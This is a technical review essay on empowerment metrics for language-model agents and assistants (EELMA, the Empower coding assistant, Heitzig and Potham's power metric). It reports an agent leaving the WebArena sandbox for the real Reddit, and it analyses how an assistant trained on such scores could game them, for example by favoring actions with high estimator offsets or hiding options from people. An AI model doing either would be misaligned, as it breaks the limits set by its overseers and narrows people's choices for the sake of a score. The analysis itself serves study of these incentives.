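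The estimates matched the counting results less well in size than in ranking. In one comparison, the average estimate was 0.149 bits in the gridworld, where counting gave 0.134, and 0.223 bits in the Tower of Hanoi, where counting gave 0.295. Counting can be wrong too, because a short record can make actions look more decisive than they are.

Another test bears on whether behavior that is easier to model scores higher. A language model reworded the description of each game position, so that the same position appeared in many phrasings, while the moves and their effects stayed the same. The gridworld estimate barely changed (0.155 bits), but the Tower of Hanoi estimate fell from 0.223 bits to 0.025. With varied wording, the estimator missed most of the agent's influence in Tower of Hanoi, so a record that became more uniform might score higher because of an estimator artifact, without any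 change in influence.

### The gap below capacity

Song and colleagues also used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate capacity. They made the games harder by increasing the number of boxes on a 4-by-4 grid from four to seven and the number of disks from three to five. As the games got harder, the agents' rewards fell and their effective empowerment fell further below capacity. Since the rules still allowed the agents to do more, the growing gap suggests that the models were failing to use options they had.

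The size of the gap depends on how the calculation treats later moves. The appendix describes sampling later states by making repeated moves, but doesn't make clear whether the maximum covers the whole sequence or only the first move. If it covers only the first move and later moves are random, the result isn't a true upper bound. In the switch example, someone whose later flips are random scores only 0.007 bits even with the best first choice, while someone who flips one time in ten scores 0.034 bits without choosing especially well.

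### Variety and influence in the same sessions

*τ-Bench* tests customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has software tools and a set of company policies. The benchmark grades the agent by comparing the database after the conversation with the correct final state. Song and colleagues ran three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in both domains. The more capable models made fewer distinct tool calls.

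They also tested agents on WebArena, a set of copies of real websites, including online shops, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. The table shows how estimated empowerment and five simpler measures correlated with reward, which is larger when the agent finishes sooner. Visitation entropy is the variety of states an agent passes through, and action entropy is the variety of its actions.

| Measure | Customer service (6 points) | WebArena (16 points) |
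|---|---|---|
| Estimated empowerment | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Share of states that are unique | 0.60 | −0.38 |
| State coverage | −0.20 | −0.04 |
| Session length | −0.54 | −0.12 |
| Action entropy | −0.54 | 0.09 |
| Visitation entropy | −0.71 | 0.16 |

In customer service, then, agents that visited more varied states earned less, while agents with higher estimated influence earned more. A formula shows how the two measures can come apart. For a single step, two identities that Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, sets out combine to give

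H(S′) = I(A; S′|S) + H(S′|A, S) + I(S; S′)

The left side is the variety of states the agent reaches. On the right, the first term is effective empowerment, the second is the randomness that remains once we know the state and the action, and the third is the information the present state alone gives about the next one. Unpredictable tool responses, or getting stuck in a different place in each session, can therefore increase the variety of states an agent reaches without giving it any influence. An agent that learns to avoid these problems may visit fewer states but have more control over which ones it visits.

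The customer-service figures are weak evidence that this happened, because there are only six points (three models in two domains). If the six pairs of ranks were random, a correlation this strong, positive or negative, would occur about one time in seven. Pooling the domains can also produce a high correlation by itself. If every airline result had a higher score and a higher reward than every retail result, the correlation would be 0.77 even if the scores ranked the three models backward in retail.

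Something close to that problem did arise in the retail tasks, where the agents failed almost everything and weak models scored high on estimated empowerment by producing a variety of invalid calls. In the airline tasks, estimated empowerment rose with performance. Song and colleagues therefore treat the pooled correlations as descriptive. The negative correlations for variety also come mainly from retail, so they partly reflect weak models making many different mistakes, not just strong models using fewer distinct actions.

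The WebArena correlation of 0.39 is also modest, and one model shows why a high score need not mean good work. Qwen2.5-32B, the only open-weight model in this test, left the test environment in 43 of 106 sessions on the discussion forum, a copy of Reddit. That was more than twice the rate of any other model, and most of its outside visits were to the real Reddit. These visits contributed to a high score even though they didn't help with the task. The exact quantity that the score estimates may well have risen too, since typing an outside address changes what the agent sees next.

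Results for the other three models on the forum tasks show a similar mismatch. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks, GPT-4o 14% and GPT-4o-mini 5%. Their estimated empowerment was 0.39, 0.71 and 0.42 bits respectively, so the most and least successful of the three scored about the same. In a plain-language summary for ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the work in 2026, Song and colleagues describe empowerment as a reliable predictor of performance in web browsing and customer service. The results support only the weaker claim that it predicted performance better than the simpler measures did.

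### Narrowing through skill and narrowing through loss

An agent's repertoire can narrow through skill, when it learns which actions are useless and drops them, or through loss, when it stops using actions that were useful.

Suppose a customer-service agent can make six calls. Three work, and each changes the database differently: one issues a refund, one corrects an address and one cancels an order. The other three are invalid and leave it unchanged. The table gives the exact effective empowerment for several repertoires, assuming the agent uses each call in the repertoire equally often.

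| Calls in use | Entropy of actions | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Three working, three invalid | 2.58 | 1.79 |
| Three working, one invalid | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Three working | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Two working, one invalid | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Three invalid | 1.58 | 0 |

Dropping two of the invalid calls makes the agent more skilled and raises its score from 1.79 bits to 2.00. Dropping the last invalid call also makes it more skilled but lowers the score to 1.58, because leaving the database unchanged counts as an outcome like any other. An agent that keeps one invalid call but can no longer issue refunds also scores 1.58, and its actions have the same entropy as the skilled agent's. Measuring variety alongside influence therefore doesn't distinguish the two agents, but a record of which requests each one completed would.

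Losing an option can even raise the score, as it did for the person in the hall who could no longer reach the garden. If all six calls remain available, capacity is 2 bits in every row of this table, so it doesn't distinguish the agents either.

The last row also suggests how varied invalid calls could score high in retail. Its value is 0 only if the recorded state is the database. If the state includes the software's replies, and each invalid call returns a different error message, the same three calls score 1.58 bits. That estimate would be correct, because the agent does control which error message appears. The problem would be that the state includes things that don't matter to the customer.

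Song and colleagues normally told each model to reason in writing before it chose an action. When they removed this instruction, estimated empowerment fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01 in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 in the Tower of Hanoi, and rewards fell as well. The fall is good evidence that the models lost influence, but it doesn't show whether their repertoires narrowed, because a model that keeps repeating one blocked move would score close to 0, and so would a model that moves erratically and undoes its own work. Similarly, in the switch example, someone who never flips scores 0 and someone who flips half the time scores 0.007.

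### Leftover terms in the estimate

EELMA's two matching scores do not equal the log-probabilities it needs. Each contains an extra term:

with the action: log P(s⁺|s, a) − log P(s⁺) − log C₁

without the action: log P(s⁺|s) − log P(s⁺) − log C₂

Subtracting the second from the first removes P(s⁺), but leaves log C₂ − log C₁ added to the quantity EELMA is supposed to measure. C₁ and C₂ would cancel if they were the same constant, but Song and colleagues caution that they can depend on the state and the action, and need not cancel.

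This happens because the matching task has the network score a list of possible futures for each present, and training depends only on the differences between those scores. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as scores of 13, 11 and 10. Training therefore doesn't stop the network from adding an offset of 10 to every score for one action and nothing to the scores for another. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this offset as an arbitrary function of the state and action, which means that many different networks are equally optimal. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about training robots, and adds that raw scores are not comparable between actions unless something constrains the offset. Its method includes a penalty to constrain it.

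EELMA's published training objective has no such penalty, and it matches in only one direction, from presents to futures. ESR also matches futures to presents. This compares different presents with each other, so with enough data it should force their offsets to agree. EELMA's estimates therefore deserve less trust than ESR's on this point.

In the hall with two rooms, suppose going left and going right always work, but the leftover term offsets the estimate by +0.3 bits whenever the agent goes left and by −0.1 whenever it goes right. An agent that uses both equally has an exact value of 1 bit and an estimate of 1.1. If it always goes left, the exact value is 0 and the estimate is 0.3. If it always goes right, the exact value is also 0 and the estimate is −0.1. The even mix still gets the highest estimate, and always going left would beat it only if the two offsets differed by more than 2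 bits. But the exact values in the text games were only a few tenths of a bit, so much smaller offsets could change the ranking there.

The negative estimates for failed logins show that errors of this kind occur in practice. GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page, and it logged in during 137 of 182 sessions. Typing a valid password averaged 0.210 bits, while typing an invalid one averaged −0.152 bits over 265 attempts. Belikov notes that a single action and outcome can have a negative value, but the exact average over all the outcomes that can follow an action cannot be negative. A negative offset for failed attempts would produce negative averages like these.

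In an appendix, the EELMA paper also describes its estimate as a lower bound that happens to fall below 0. But a lower bound shouldn't exceed the true value on average, and the gridworld estimate was higher than the one obtained by counting. Subtracting one estimate from another generally removes such guarantees. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) points out that even if two entropy estimates are both sure to be too high, their difference can be too high or too low. EELMA's estimate can likewise err in either direction, so a rise after narrowing could be real, exaggerated or entirely an artifact.

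So far these errors have affected only measurements. Song and colleagues used EELMA to evaluate agents that other methods had already trained, so no agent was rewarded for raising its score. They suggest that developers could use EELMA as a training objective for language-model agents. An agent trained this way would control its own repertoire directly, as skill-learning agents do, and could raise its reward by favoring whichever actions had the highest offsets.

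## The Empower coding assistant (2025): completing what the programmer was likely to type

Ellis and colleagues used effective empowerment to choose what to train an assistant on. Their method, Empower, produces a coding assistant that, like GitHub Copilot, suggests how a program might continue and lets the programmer accept or reject the suggestion. Much of any program is boilerplate that most people would write the same way. Such text is easy to predict, so we learn little from it about what the program will become. Ellis and colleagues therefore want the assistant to write the predictable parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

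With this method, a person's estimated empowerment falls when they become easier to model, and the assistant gains nothing in training by making anyone predictable. People might still write more predictable code when they use such an assistant, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Where a suggestion stops

Empower starts with a collection of finished programs and turns them into training examples:

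1. Pick a program and cut it at some point. Call the text before the cut s.
2. Have a language model, the scorer, calculate how likely it finds the text that actually follows.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose total surprise, −log₂ π̂(continuation | s), stays below a threshold η. Here π̂ is the scorer's probability.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation when it sees s.

The scorer is the assistant's base model, before any of this training. It receives the code so far but not the problem the program is meant to solve, so a line doesn't count as obvious just because the problem requires it.

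A threshold of η means the scorer must give the whole continuation a probability above 2^−η. Ellis and colleagues used η = 0.32 with simulated programmers, which requires a probability above about 80%. They used η = 4 with real people because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. That threshold requires a probability above only about 6%.

For example, suppose a program contains "for i in" and the scorer gives the next pieces these probabilities:

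| Next piece | Probability | Probability of everything so far | Total surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| range | 0.98 | 98% | 0.03 |
| ( | 0.99 | 97% | 0.04 |
| n | 0.85 | 82% | 0.28 |
| ): | 0.90 | 74% | 0.43 |
| if | 0.30 | 22% | 2.17 |
| grid | 0.20 | 4% | 4.49 |

The training example stops after "range(n" with the lower threshold, but with the higher one it also includes the start of an "if" statement, which the scorer had given a low probability. The difference grows in long stretches of routine code. If every piece had a probability of 95%, the example would include 4 pieces with the lower threshold and 54 with the higher one.

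Ellis and colleagues say their assistant "completes the obvious and no more". That description fits the 80% threshold better than the threshold they used with people.

### From influence to surprise

The link to effective empowerment takes two steps. Let A be what the person types next and S⁺ the text at a later point. Then

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s) ≤ H(A | s)

because the term being subtracted can't be negative. A person's influence through their next action is therefore at most the entropy of that action. Calculating this entropy would require the person's true probabilities, so the second step replaces it with the scorer's surprise at the one thing the person actually typed.

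An upper bound suits this purpose because, when it is low, the person's influence through that piece of text must be low too, and they lose little by letting the assistant write it. A high bound is much less informative, since the actual influence may be high or low. For example, someone who is equally likely to call a variable "count" or "total" makes a choice with 1 bit of entropy. That choice has a full bit of influence if S⁺ is the text of the program, where the name stays visible, but none if S⁺ is what the program does when it runs.

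Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this kind of mismatch can be severe when an assistant maximizes capacity. The assistant can choose an interface that gives a person control over irrelevant details instead of one that lets them achieve every goal they might have. The consequence is milder in Empower, where overrating a variable name only means the person has to type it.

Using a single observation causes a different problem. Suppose that at some point a programmer writes "return" nine times in ten and "raise", which reports an error, one time in ten. The entropy is 0.47 bits, above the lower threshold, but the surprise is 0.15 bits for "return" and 3.32 bits for "raise". Empower therefore keeps "return" as a suggestion and leaves out "raise", even if the scorer's probabilities are exactly right. The assistant learns to suggest "return" at a point where the programmer sometimes needs "raise".

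### Why a better-modeled person gets a lower estimate

Averaged over what the person types, the surprise is

average surprise = H(A | s) + D_KL(π ‖ π̂)

where π is the person's policy and the second term is the scorer's misfit. The decoder bounds used in skill learning subtract the model's error, so behavior that the model recognizes gets a higher score. Here the error is added, and behavior that the model recognizes gets a lower one.

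The table shows four programmers who name a loop counter either "i" or "idx". The scorer assigns a probability of 90% to "i" and 10% to "idx". Values are in bits.

| What the programmer writes | Entropy | Misfit | Average surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "i" 90%, "idx" 10% | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
| "idx" 90%, "i" 10% | 0.47 | 2.54 | 3.00 |
| Always "i" | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Always "idx" | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

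The first two programmers are equally regular, but the second appears to have over six times as much influence because their habit is unusual. With the lower threshold, Empower would usually include the first programmer's choice in the completion but stop before the second's. If developers fitted the scorer to the second programmer's code, its predictions would match their habit and the continuations would get longer.

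With an exact scorer, narrowing always lowers this estimate, because using fewer actions, or using them less evenly, reduces entropy. In the hall with two rooms, giving up the coin toss raises effective empowerment but lowers the entropy bound from 1.58 bits to 1 bit.

Narrowing can still raise the estimate when the scorer is inexact. If the second programmer stops using "i" altogether, their average surprise rises from 3.00 bits to 3.32, even though their choice then has no entropy. This increase is an artifact of the estimator, which favors habits to which the model assigns low probability.

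### What training rewards

The assistant would not be rewarded for any of these changes. Ellis and colleagues selected every continuation before training began, using a fixed scorer. Training then made the assistant more likely to reproduce the selected text. Its suggestions could not change the programs, the scores or the habits of whoever wrote the programs. The answer to the second and third of the four questions set out at the start is therefore no. The surprise score only determines where each training example ends, so it isn't a reward.

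A different training signal could change that answer. Ellis and colleagues evaluate assistants partly by a discounted pass rate, which is 0 for an incorrect program and otherwise

0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

The formula counts tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process, in both the suggestions the programmer has to read and the code they write themselves. A correct program that took 500 tokens of reading and 200 of writing scores 0.86. The researchers note that optimizing this measure directly would require data from real interactions or an accurate model of a person.

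If developers did train on it with live users, an assistant could earn more reward when users settle for its usual suggestions, because they would write less. Training on acceptance rates could create a similar incentive. In both cases the assistant would influence the people whose behavior determines its reward, which doesn't happen in Empower.

### Results with a simulated programmer

The first experiment used 554 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. Google's Gemma-3-27B simulated the programmer. In each round, the assistant made a suggestion, which Gemma accepted or rejected before adding up to 10 tokens of its own. Sessions lasted up to 50 rounds. The table shows how often the finished program passed every test.

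| Assistant's base model | Empower | Trained on the next 20 tokens | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 6.2% |

Empower's pass rate was about twice that of the alternatives or higher. Acceptance rates differed much less. Gemma accepted 67% of suggestions from the Llama version of Empower and 65% from the untrained Llama model, although the pass rates were 17.6% and 6.4%. The comparison didn't test Gemma alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the assistants helped.

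Gemma had also written the programs used for training, one attempted solution for each of 4,138 problems, and the researchers kept the attempts whether or not they worked. The assistant therefore learned from the same simulated programmer it later helped. These conditions favor the assistant's predictions, so the results don't show how well the method works for someone whose style isn't in the training data.

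The 2025 version of the paper reported an average improvement of 192% over a trained baseline. The closest match in the published results is a single pairing, Llama-3.1-8B assisting a larger Llama model, where the pass rate was 28.2% compared with the baseline's 9.7%. With Gemma as the programmer, the improvements over the same baseline were 107%, 151% and 93%. Ellis and colleagues left the 192% figure out of the ICML 2026 abstract, which reports only the study with people.

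### Results with 18 people

In that study, each participant worked on one of two problems, simulating either a player who walks around a grid with lava squares or a keyboard with unusual toggle keys. They worked without help for up to 25 minutes, then started over twice, with a different assistant each time, for 15 minutes each. One assistant was a Llama-3.1-8B model trained with Empower, and the other was the same model without that training, limited to suggestions of 20 tokens. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant came first.

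| Measure | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The difference in enjoyment, 14 people against 4, was statistically significant (p = 0.015), but the difference in relevance was not. Although Empower's acceptance rate was higher, people accepted fewer of its suggestions, about 17 compared with about 21 from the other assistant, because it made fewer. The reported p-value for acceptance, 0.0002, is about what you get by treating all of the roughly 9,700 suggestions as independent. Suggestions to the same person are not independent, so it probably overstates the certainty.

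The results suggest that people like an assistant that interrupts less and guesses less far ahead. The study didn't compare Empower with another trained assistant, so this preference could be due to shorter suggestions or additional training on Python programs rather than the empowerment idea.

Neither experiment measured how varied the programmer's code was. The human study was also poorly suited to detecting narrowing. Participants first solved a problem without an assistant and then solved the same problem twice more, so they had already made many of their decisions before they saw a suggestion. Any loss of variety could have come from repetition. In the other experiment, Gemma could not form a lasting habit, although accepting a suggestion could affect the rest of that program.

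### Whether suggestions make people more predictable

Accepting a suggestion that matches what the programmer was about to type saves time without changing the resulting code. The programmer's repertoire can narrow only when they accept a suggestion that differs from what they would have written.

This does happen with predictive keyboards. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to write captions for 12 images on their phones. Each person wrote four captions with three suggested words always visible, four without suggestions, and four with suggestions that appeared only when the keyboard's model was confident. The researchers counted a word as unpredictable if the model would not have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test even to captions written without suggestions.

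| Suggestions | Unpredictable words per caption | Total words per caption |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.69 | 14.62 |
| Only when confident | 5.83 | 13.36 |
| Always | 5.55 | 13.86 |

Both kinds of suggestion removed about one unpredictable word per caption. The version that made suggestions only when its predictions were confident is the closest to Empower, and it had no clear advantage over the one that always made them. Arnold and colleagues propose that people sometimes replaced an unusual word with a suggested one, such as "man" for "hitter", and sometimes skipped a word because the keyboard offered the one after it. But a caption takes much less planning than a program and doesn't have to pass any tests.

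Evidence from programming is mixed and depends on what researchers count as similar. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared 61,565 Python programs submitted to 285 contests on the data-science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. After ChatGPT appeared, the similarity of the programs' underlying approaches did not change significantly, but the wording of the code became more alike. The clearest example is the random seed, an arbitrary number that makes a program's random choices repeatable. About 42% of programs that set a seed used the number 42 when ChatGPT came out, and almost 92% did by May 2026.

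The convergence was strongest in routine work, such as naming variables and loading and plotting data, and didn't extend to the choice of machine-learning algorithm. Burtch suggests that people specify the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. Empower is designed for a similar division of labor. If Burtch is right, much of the narrowing would affect choices that people don't mind giving up.

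*Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026) found that people who had help from a language model wrote more correct programs in algorithmic tasks, which resemble the problems used to test Empower. But their programs clustered around a few dominant strategies, even when the researchers compared only correct solutions. The study found no such effect in system design tasks. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) found no uniform increase in code similarity after developers adopted AI tools. The result varied with the programming language and how the researchers represented the code.

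These three studies of programming compare people with each other, but an action repertoire belongs to one person. If a programmer who always used 7 as a seed switches to always using 42, as others do, the group becomes more alike but the programmer's own choices are no less varied. Each person could also settle into a different routine, which would narrow their repertoires without making the group more alike. A direct test of narrowing would follow the same programmers over time and measure how varied their choices are in similar situations.

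### Retraining on code that people and assistants wrote together

Ellis and colleagues trained each assistant once. A company offering such an assistant might instead retrain it regularly on its users' recent code, some of which the assistant would have suggested. The training text would then depend partly on the assistant, and any narrowing in what users write could carry over into later versions. This is a conjecture, because none of the studies described here isolates the effect of such retraining.

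Suppose a programmer picks the usual option 82% of the time at some point in their code. That option has a surprise of 0.29 bits, so the lower threshold allows the assistant to suggest it. If the programmer accepts the suggestion in a quarter of the cases where they would have written something else, the share of unusual choices falls from 18% to 13.5%. A scorer fitted to the new code gives the usual option a probability of 86.5%, or a surprise of 0.21 bits.

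That leaves more room under the threshold. If the next piece of code has a probability of 95%, adding it would have brought the total to 0.36 bits before retraining, which is over the threshold, but now brings it to 0.28. The assistant can therefore learn a longer suggestion that covers another choice. The share of unusual choices at the first point stays at 13.5% if the programmer's own preferences don't change. If using the assistant changes those preferences, so that the programmer would make unusual choices 13.5% of the time even without it, another round would reduce the share to about 10%.

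This loop does not require a reward for predictability. Each round of training could consist of copying a fixed set of programs, and the assistant would have no incentive to influence the next set. The effect would come from the developers' decision to collect new data from people who had used the previous version. Keeping the original scorer would stop suggestions from getting longer in this way, though the assistant could still learn from the narrower code.

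Automatic actions could strengthen the loop. Ellis and colleagues suggest extending Empower to assistants that predict what a person would do and then do it for them. Suppose someone archives nine in ten issues of a newsletter and reads the other one. Archiving has a surprise of 0.15 bits, well under the lower threshold, so the assistant archives every issue. Unless the person intervenes, the log now shows them archiving ten times out of ten. A scorer trained on that log would predict archiving with no uncertainty, although the person might still have wanted to read one issue in ten.

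## Heitzig and Potham's power metric (2026): a model of behavior for every possible goal

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) describe an assistant with a model of how a person would act for each goal the person might have. To measure the person's power, the assistant calculates the chance of reaching each goal and adds up the results, without trying to work out which goal the person actually has. The measure uses information that can be missing from a log of behavior. For example, a log in which someone archives every issue of a newsletter doesn't show whether they would have managed to read one if they had wanted to.

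A person can be predictable because they reliably do whatever achieves their goal, or because they do the same thing whatever their goal is. These look alike in a log of actions, but because the metric models behavior for every possible goal, it scores the first kind much higher. However, it also rewards an assistant for offering fewer options to people who make mistakes, which Heitzig and Potham present as an advantage.

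### From goals to bits

A goal g is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The person's capability to attain it from state s is

C_g(s) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ · E[C_g(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If everything ends without the person reaching the goal, C_g is 0. The average E assumes that the person acts as the model predicts for someone with goal g. Apart from the discount for delay, C_g is therefore the probability that they reach it.

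The person's power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals. Someone who can reach any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, which is also the capacity of a channel with k certain outcomes.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 to satisfy an axiom Heitzig and Potham call the reliability preference, which states that power rises when capability moves from a goal the person is less likely to reach to one they are more likely to reach. In their example, a choice between two certain outcomes should count for more than a choice between two coin tosses. If the tosses have four different results and ζ is 2, the certain outcomes give 2 × 1² = 2, or 1 bit, and the tosses give 4 × 0.5² = 1, or 0 bits. Capacity is 1 bit in both cases.

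Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, partly for symmetry. With that value, a person whose outcome is pure chance scores as far below 0 as a person with full control scores above it.

### Doing what they want, or the same thing regardless

In the hall with two rooms, let the possible goals be to end up in the left room or in the right room. The table uses ζ = 2 and ignores the discount. Its values for effective empowerment are for a person who wants each room equally often.

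| How the person acts | Success when they want left | Success when they want right | Power | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always enters the room they want | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Enters the room they want 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 0.70 | 1 |
| Enters the room they want 65% of the time | 65% | 65% | −0.24 | 1 |
| Always goes left | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Picks a room at random | 50% | 50% | −1 | 1 |

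Effective empowerment is 1 bit in four of the rows because the person uses both actions equally and the result of each action is certain. Unlike effective empowerment, power depends on whether the person ends up where they wanted to be, so the person who chooses at random is at the top of the scale for effective empowerment and at the bottom for power.

The metric also treats a preference differently from a rigid habit. If someone goes left every day because they like the room on the left, but would go right if they wanted to, their power is 1 bit and their effective empowerment is 0. An assistant would lose reward by walling off the room on the right, even though the person never goes there.

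The confirmation prompt in the lighting example raised the ESR score by discouraging a person from using a switch. Heitzig and Potham's metric would not reward the prompt either, because it would lower the person's chance of changing the lights when they wanted to, and therefore their power.

But the third and fourth rows show that a person who reaches their chosen room 65% of the time would score higher if they ignored their goals and always went left. With two goals, this is true of anyone who succeeds less than about 71% of the time. Among people who ignore their goals, the more predictable ones always score higher.

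The negative values arise because these goals cover only the two end points. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state, including the hall, to satisfy some goal. Meeting that requirement would add 1 to every sum and prevent negative scores, but the rows would stay in the same order.

The reliability preference can also favor a default that makes one goal easier and another harder. Suppose a person using the room app reaches either room 75% of the time, which gives them 0.17 bits of power. The assistant then preselects the left room. The person now always succeeds when they want the left room, but only 40% of the time when they want the right one. Their average success falls from 75% to 70%, but their power rises to 0.21 bits.

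### Where the model of behavior comes from

The metric's advantage over a log depends on knowing what people would do to pursue goals they may never have had. *Goal-conditioned* models, which predict actions from a situation and a goal, are common in reinforcement learning. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) describes one way to train them on recorded behavior. The method treats each recording as a successful example of pursuing whatever state the agent reached, even if it intended something else.

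This works for training an agent, but it could badly misestimate a person's power. If someone presses the left and right buttons at random, every press of "left" counts as a successful attempt to reach the left room. The model would learn that the person always picks the correct button, and their power would appear to be 1 bit instead of −1. If someone always goes left, the recordings contain no examples of wanting the right room, so the model has to extrapolate what they would do if they wanted it.

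The number of goals is another difficulty. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) tested artificial agents in a survival game. A standard method that learned about one goal from each step did relatively worse as the number of goals grew. The paper's method, which learns about every goal from each step, performed steadily beyond 150 goals. This helps with the amount of computation, but it doesn't provide evidence about goals a person hasn't pursued.

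Heitzig and Potham take the behavior model as given. In an appendix, they sketch one in which a person sometimes follows a habit and otherwise chooses deliberately but makes mistakes. If the habit is always to go left and the person makes no mistakes when choosing deliberately, power is 1 bit without the habit, 0.32 bits when the person follows it half the time, and 0 bits when they always follow it. In this example, the assistant gains by weakening the habit.

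### How many options to offer

The clearest reward for narrowing comes from a result about menus. An assistant chooses how many options, k, to show a person. Each option leads to a different outcome, and each outcome is a possible goal. The person chooses as in the ESR theorem, with probabilities proportional to exp(β × value), which is known as the Boltzmann rule. The option they want has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0, so the chance of picking correctly is

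C = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

A higher β means fewer mistakes. There are k goals with the same chance of success, so

I = log₂ k + ζ log₂ C

The first term grows with the menu, and the second falls as each extra option adds another way to go wrong. Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives e^β + k − 1 = ζk, and therefore

k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options. The table's last column gives the success rate of a person whose goal is equally likely to be any of 100 outcomes, including those not on the menu.

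| Options shown | Chance of picking the one they want | Power | Capacity | Success across all 100 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 | 1.00 | 2% |
| 10 | 69% | 2.25 | 3.32 | 7% |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 | 10% |
| 40 | 34% | 2.21 | 5.32 | 14% |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 | 17% |

Cutting the menu from 100 options to 19 raises power from about 1.5 bits to 2.4, while capacity falls from 6.6 bits to 4.2. With more than about 364 options, the person's power would be lower than with only one option.

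The rise is exact, the assistant causes it directly, and the assistant plans its actions to increase long-term power, so the incentive is real under the stated assumptions. Heitzig and Potham deliberately limit how hard the assistant maximizes, so it doesn't always choose the highest-scoring action, but it is more likely to choose a menu of about this size than a much larger one.

The same thing can happen in the hall where wandering is the only way to reach the garden. If the person never makes mistakes, removing wandering lowers power from 1.08 bits to 1.00. Effective empowerment rose in that case, so here the power metric corrects a fault of the behavior-based measure. But if the person follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 3, removing wandering raises power from 0.67 bits to 0.86, even though they can no longer reach the garden.

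### Whether a shorter menu helps

The argument for shorter menus is that an option has little value if people can't reliably select it. With 100 options, the person in the example gets something they didn't want five times in six. With 19, they get what they want slightly more than half the time, provided it is on the menu. Heitzig and Potham contrast this with a capacity-maximizing assistant, which would keep adding options no matter how often people chose wrongly.

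However, for the person who might want any of the 100 outcomes, the shorter menu lowers the success rate from 17% to 10%, because the assistant has removed 81 of those outcomes. Without the reliability preference (ζ = 1), the metric would depend only on this overall success rate, and longer menus would always score higher. The 19-option menu therefore scores highest because the metric is designed to weight a few dependable goals above many undependable ones, and the person's mistakes alone would not produce this result.

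A shorter menu makes more sense if the assistant removes options that hardly anyone wants. But the basic metric weights every goal equally, so it gives the assistant no reason to remove those options first.

Heitzig and Potham suggest an extension in which the assistant learns which goals are likely and weights them accordingly. This could make the cuts less harmful, but it could also bring back the weakness of behavior-based measures. If someone always goes left, the assistant may conclude that they never want to go right and give almost no weight to reaching the room on the right.

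The result also depends on how people make mistakes. Under the Boltzmann rule, every added option makes a mistake more likely, even if the menu is in alphabetical order and the person knows the name of what they want. Elsewhere in the paper, Heitzig and Potham use a model in which a person errs at a fixed rate. If people choose wrongly 10% of the time regardless of the menu's length, power rises from 3.94 bits with 19 options to 6.34 bits with 100, which removes the incentive to shorten the menu.

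Even under the Boltzmann rule, the best number of options rises steeply with β, from 6 at β = 2 to 19 at β = 3 and 54 at β = 4. An assistant that slightly underestimates someone's competence could therefore remove most of the options they can handle.

An assistant that can only hide options will tend to hide them, but one that can also organize them can score higher by doing that instead. Suppose it sorts the 100 options into ten folders of ten, and a person who opens the wrong folder can't go back. Inside the correct folder, they pick the right option 69% of the time. Opening that folder is therefore worth 0.69 to them, and by the same rule they open it 47% of the time. They reach each of the 100 goals with a probability of 32%, which gives a power of 3.4 bits. Capacity stays at 6.64 bits, and both power and the overall success rate are higher than with either the full menu or the short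 one.

### Making people more reliable

The assistant can also raise a person's power by helping them choose better, perhaps by teaching them to use the software. If the person's β rises from 3 to 4, their power with all 100 options rises from 1.5 bits to 3.7, a bigger gain than from cutting the menu. Heitzig and Potham expect their assistant to provide useful information and teach skills, but they describe this as an intuition and don't prove it.

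They also let β vary with the situation, which gives the assistant a reason to prefer situations in which people make fewer mistakes. It might schedule important decisions for when a person is rested, or keep them away from unfamiliar places and tasks, where they would make more mistakes at first. An assistant that gives enough weight to the future should accept some early mistakes, but only if its model predicts that practice will improve the person's later choices.

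Becoming more reliable at achieving a goal can also narrow the range of actions a person uses for it. Suppose someone takes three routes to work equally often. One gives them a 99% chance of arriving on time and the other two give them 90% each, so their overall chance is 93%. If they always take the best route, their chance rises to 99%. If the same happened for all their goals, their power would rise by 0.18 bits. This kind of narrowing comes with skill, and many people would welcome it.

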